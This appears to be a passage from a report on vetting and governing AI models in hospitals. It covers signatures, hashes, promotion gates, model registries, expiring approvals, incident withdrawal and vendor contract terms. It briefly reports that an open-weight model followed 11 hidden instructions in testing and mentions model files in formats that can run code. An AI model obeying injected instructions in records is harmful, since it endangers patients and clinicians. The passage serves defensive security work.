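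The open-weight model has the best evidence of integrity, because the hospital can check every file itself. But it followed 11 hidden instructions, so the hospital allows it to read records and write summaries but not to use tools. If clinicians are happy to look up drugs themselves, it may be the better choice, since the records never leave the hospital.

The fine-tune made the fewest errors, and doctors who saw the results might well ask for it. But the hospital still doesn't know who made the model or what went into it, so the model can't have access to patient records. The hospital can use it to rewrite public health leaflets in plain language, and staff can check the output.

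*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) gives an example in which a team downloads a similar model, unsigned and in a format that can run code. An automatic check quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by repackaging the files or supplying a signature. A signature would be only limited help to the hospital, because it would come from an account nobody there can connect to a real person or company. A better solution would be to obtain the training examples, inspect them and repeat the fine-tuning on the signed open-weight model, so that the hospital has its own record of how it made the model. This is impossible if the examples are another hospital's private letters.

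None of the three models may file summaries in the record, because none has a signed training record or remote attestation. A clinician reads the summary, corrects it and files it under their own login. The high tier also requires a bias assessment and a tested fallback before the hospital starts using either of the first two models.

### Making the decision stick

Approving a model does little good if an engineer can load a different file the next day. Tan and colleagues propose a *promotion gate*, a program that every model must pass before it enters a trusted environment. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and build records, and scans the files. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and saves the reasons in a machine-readable format. The gate is still a design. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how many attacks it would catch, how much it would slow deployment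 and how often it would stop harmless models, but they have no results yet.

A gate can also enforce rules unrelated to signatures. CoSAI gives the example of forbidding Pickle files even if the publisher has signed them. Sigstore designed its signing software so that model hubs and machine-learning libraries could build it in, and each customer would not have to write its own checks.

The gate needs a registry of approved models to check against. For the open-weight model, the hospital would record the version, the expected signer, the access it approved, the person responsible and the date the approval expires. It would also record a hash. CoSAI suggests combining the hashes of all the model's files into a single hash, so that every document about the model can refer to the same short value.

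Models can also enter an organisation's systems without an access review. The Health Sector Coordinating Council says many organisations discover AI that nobody had assessed, which arrived in updates to medical devices or in new features of their records systems. It suggests looking for network traffic to known AI services and keeping AI features in purchased software turned off until someone has reviewed them.

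Approvals should expire because the evidence goes out of date. The hospital might compare the hosted model's replies with saved ones every day and review the vendor's security reports once a year. The health-sector guide calls for revalidating high-risk and critical models at least once a year.

An update should trigger a new approval. The hospital would repeat the tests on the new version in a test environment and add its hash or version name to the registry. It should also check the settings, since the Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that updates sometimes reset security settings to their defaults. A change in the task needs a new decision too, even if the model stays the same. If the clinic starts using the summaries to decide which patients to see first, the old tests no longer cover what the model does.

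After an incident, the hospital should be able to withdraw a model within minutes. It removes the version from the registry, stops any copy already running, and cancels the keys the model's software could use. Staff then return to the last approved version, or read the records themselves. They also have to find the summaries the model has already written.

In CoSAI's approach, every signed statement is a claim by a particular identity, and a customer who finds a claim to be false can stop trusting that identity. The hospital would then review every model the same developer had signed.

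Before a hospital reconnects a hosted model after a security incident, the health-sector guide's sample contract requires a report on the cause, proof that the vendor has fixed the weakness and, if attackers may have got into the vendor's own systems, an independent test. The hospital may keep the vendor disconnected until it is satisfied.

Any organisation will sometimes want to make an exception to its own rules. The exception should state what evidence is missing, why the organisation is going ahead, what extra limits apply and when the permission ends. The gate can enforce the end date. Someone other than the person who wants the model should approve the exception. In the health-sector guide, the head of information security is accountable for vetting vendors, and the department that wants the tool is only consulted. If an organisation keeps granting the same exception, it should probably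 change the rule.

### Contract terms that keep the evidence coming

Most of this upkeep depends on information from the vendor, so the organisation should secure the vendor's agreement to provide it before signing the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers sample contract terms, with periods that each hospital can negotiate.

| Term | What the guide suggests | Why it matters for access |
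|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | An audit on 30 days' notice, with 30 days for the vendor to fix any faults | The hospital can check claims it would otherwise have to believe |
| Notice of changes | Details at least 30 days before a planned update, and the right to delay or reject it | The hospital can test the new version first |
| Incident reporting | Within 2 hours for critical incidents and 24 hours for others | The hospital can withdraw access before the damage spreads |
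| Other suppliers | A list of all outside models and services, and the right to refuse particular subcontractors | The vendor cannot quietly send records to another company |
| Use of data | No training on the hospital's data without written consent | Patients' details stay out of later models |
| End of service | At least 12 to 18 months' warning | The hospital has time to assess a replacement |

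The sample clauses don't require the vendor to supply a hash, signature or build record with each release, so a buyer who wants these has to add them. A right to reject updates may be of little use for a hosted model that thousands of customers share. A promise to keep each pinned version available for a stated period is more realistic.

The open-weight model comes with no such contract, so the hospital has to watch for reports of problems itself or pay a company to support the model.

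### Objections and replies

A small hospital may have no power to demand any of this. The Health Sector Coordinating Council reports that some vendors offer one-sided contracts or refuse to sign business associate agreements. It advises small and rural organisations to focus on a short list of basic questions, and NIST's quick-start guide serves a similar purpose.

Buyers can also share the work, as they already do with FedRAMP assessments and SOC 2 reports. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how model developers can apply a common set of controls in 18 areas, including audit. If enough buyers accepted evidence based on one such list, a vendor could prepare it once, and a small hospital would see the same material as a large one. A shared assessment covers the vendor only in general, so each hospital still has to check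 that it has the right version of the model and that the model can summarise its records.

A hospital of any size can verify a published signature, scan files and run tests without the vendor's help. It can also decide what to connect, so if a vendor won't answer its questions, it can keep patients' records away from that vendor's model. This is a poor remedy if every vendor of a tool the hospital needs also refuses to answer.

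Vendors object that the evidence would reveal trade secrets. Some of it would, and many vendors will not accept the health-sector guide's questions about network design and training settings. But a hash or a signature reveals almost nothing about a model. For training data, the hospital could accept a confidential audit like the one suggested for Fernhill's claims letters.

The objection about paperwork is harder to answer. The health-sector guide contains 101 numbered questions, 69 of them specific to AI, and most have several parts. At ten minutes a question, reviewing the answers would take about 17 hours. Yet a vendor could answer them all without providing a hash or signature of the model. A hospital could therefore collect thoughtful answers to every question and still load files from an impostor, which a signature check would have caught in a few minutes.

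The best approach is to plan a check for each piece of evidence the organisation requests. There is little point in collecting a hash that nobody will recompute or a bill of materials that nobody will read. A buyer with only a day should verify the files and test the model before reading any questionnaire.

There appears to be no published survey of how many buyers require an AI bill of materials, a signature or a training record, or how many have refused a model for lack of one. Companies that sell to businesses score higher on transparency, and hub rules have influenced software signing. Both suggest that vendors would supply more evidence if large buyers made it a condition of access, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI models.
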